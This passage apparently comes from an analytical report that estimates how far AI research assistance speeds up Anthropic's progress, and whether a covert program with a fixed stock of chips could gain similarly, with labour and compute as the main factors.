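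Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, calculated how much help Anthropic's researchers must be getting. A model's capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so doubling the pace of overall progress through software alone means improving algorithms two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates the present increase at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

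A covert program with equally good AI could in principle gain as much. Under the simple formula with $a$ = 0.5, ten times the labour raises the pace by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, no matter how many chips the program has. The benefit might be more visible than at Anthropic, because a program with a fixed stock of chips gets nearly all its progress from software. But the labs of 2029 will have the same help, so the program would move faster without catching up to them.

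If experiments are the bottleneck, a covert program would gain almost nothing from ten times the labour. With equal weights and $\sigma$ = 0.5, which means that people and experiments are poor substitutes for each other, that increase would speed up a frontier lab by 82 percent. It would speed up a covert program with the compute and labour of the worked case by about half a percent, because the program already has more ideas than it can test.

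A lab whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once growth in its research compute is included. This doesn't contradict METR's confidence that training compute wasn't the cause, because chips for experiments come from a separate budget. If Tadepalli is right, much of the acceleration came from buying more chips to test the extra ideas Anthropic's AI helped produce, which a covert program with a fixed and ageing stock couldn't do.
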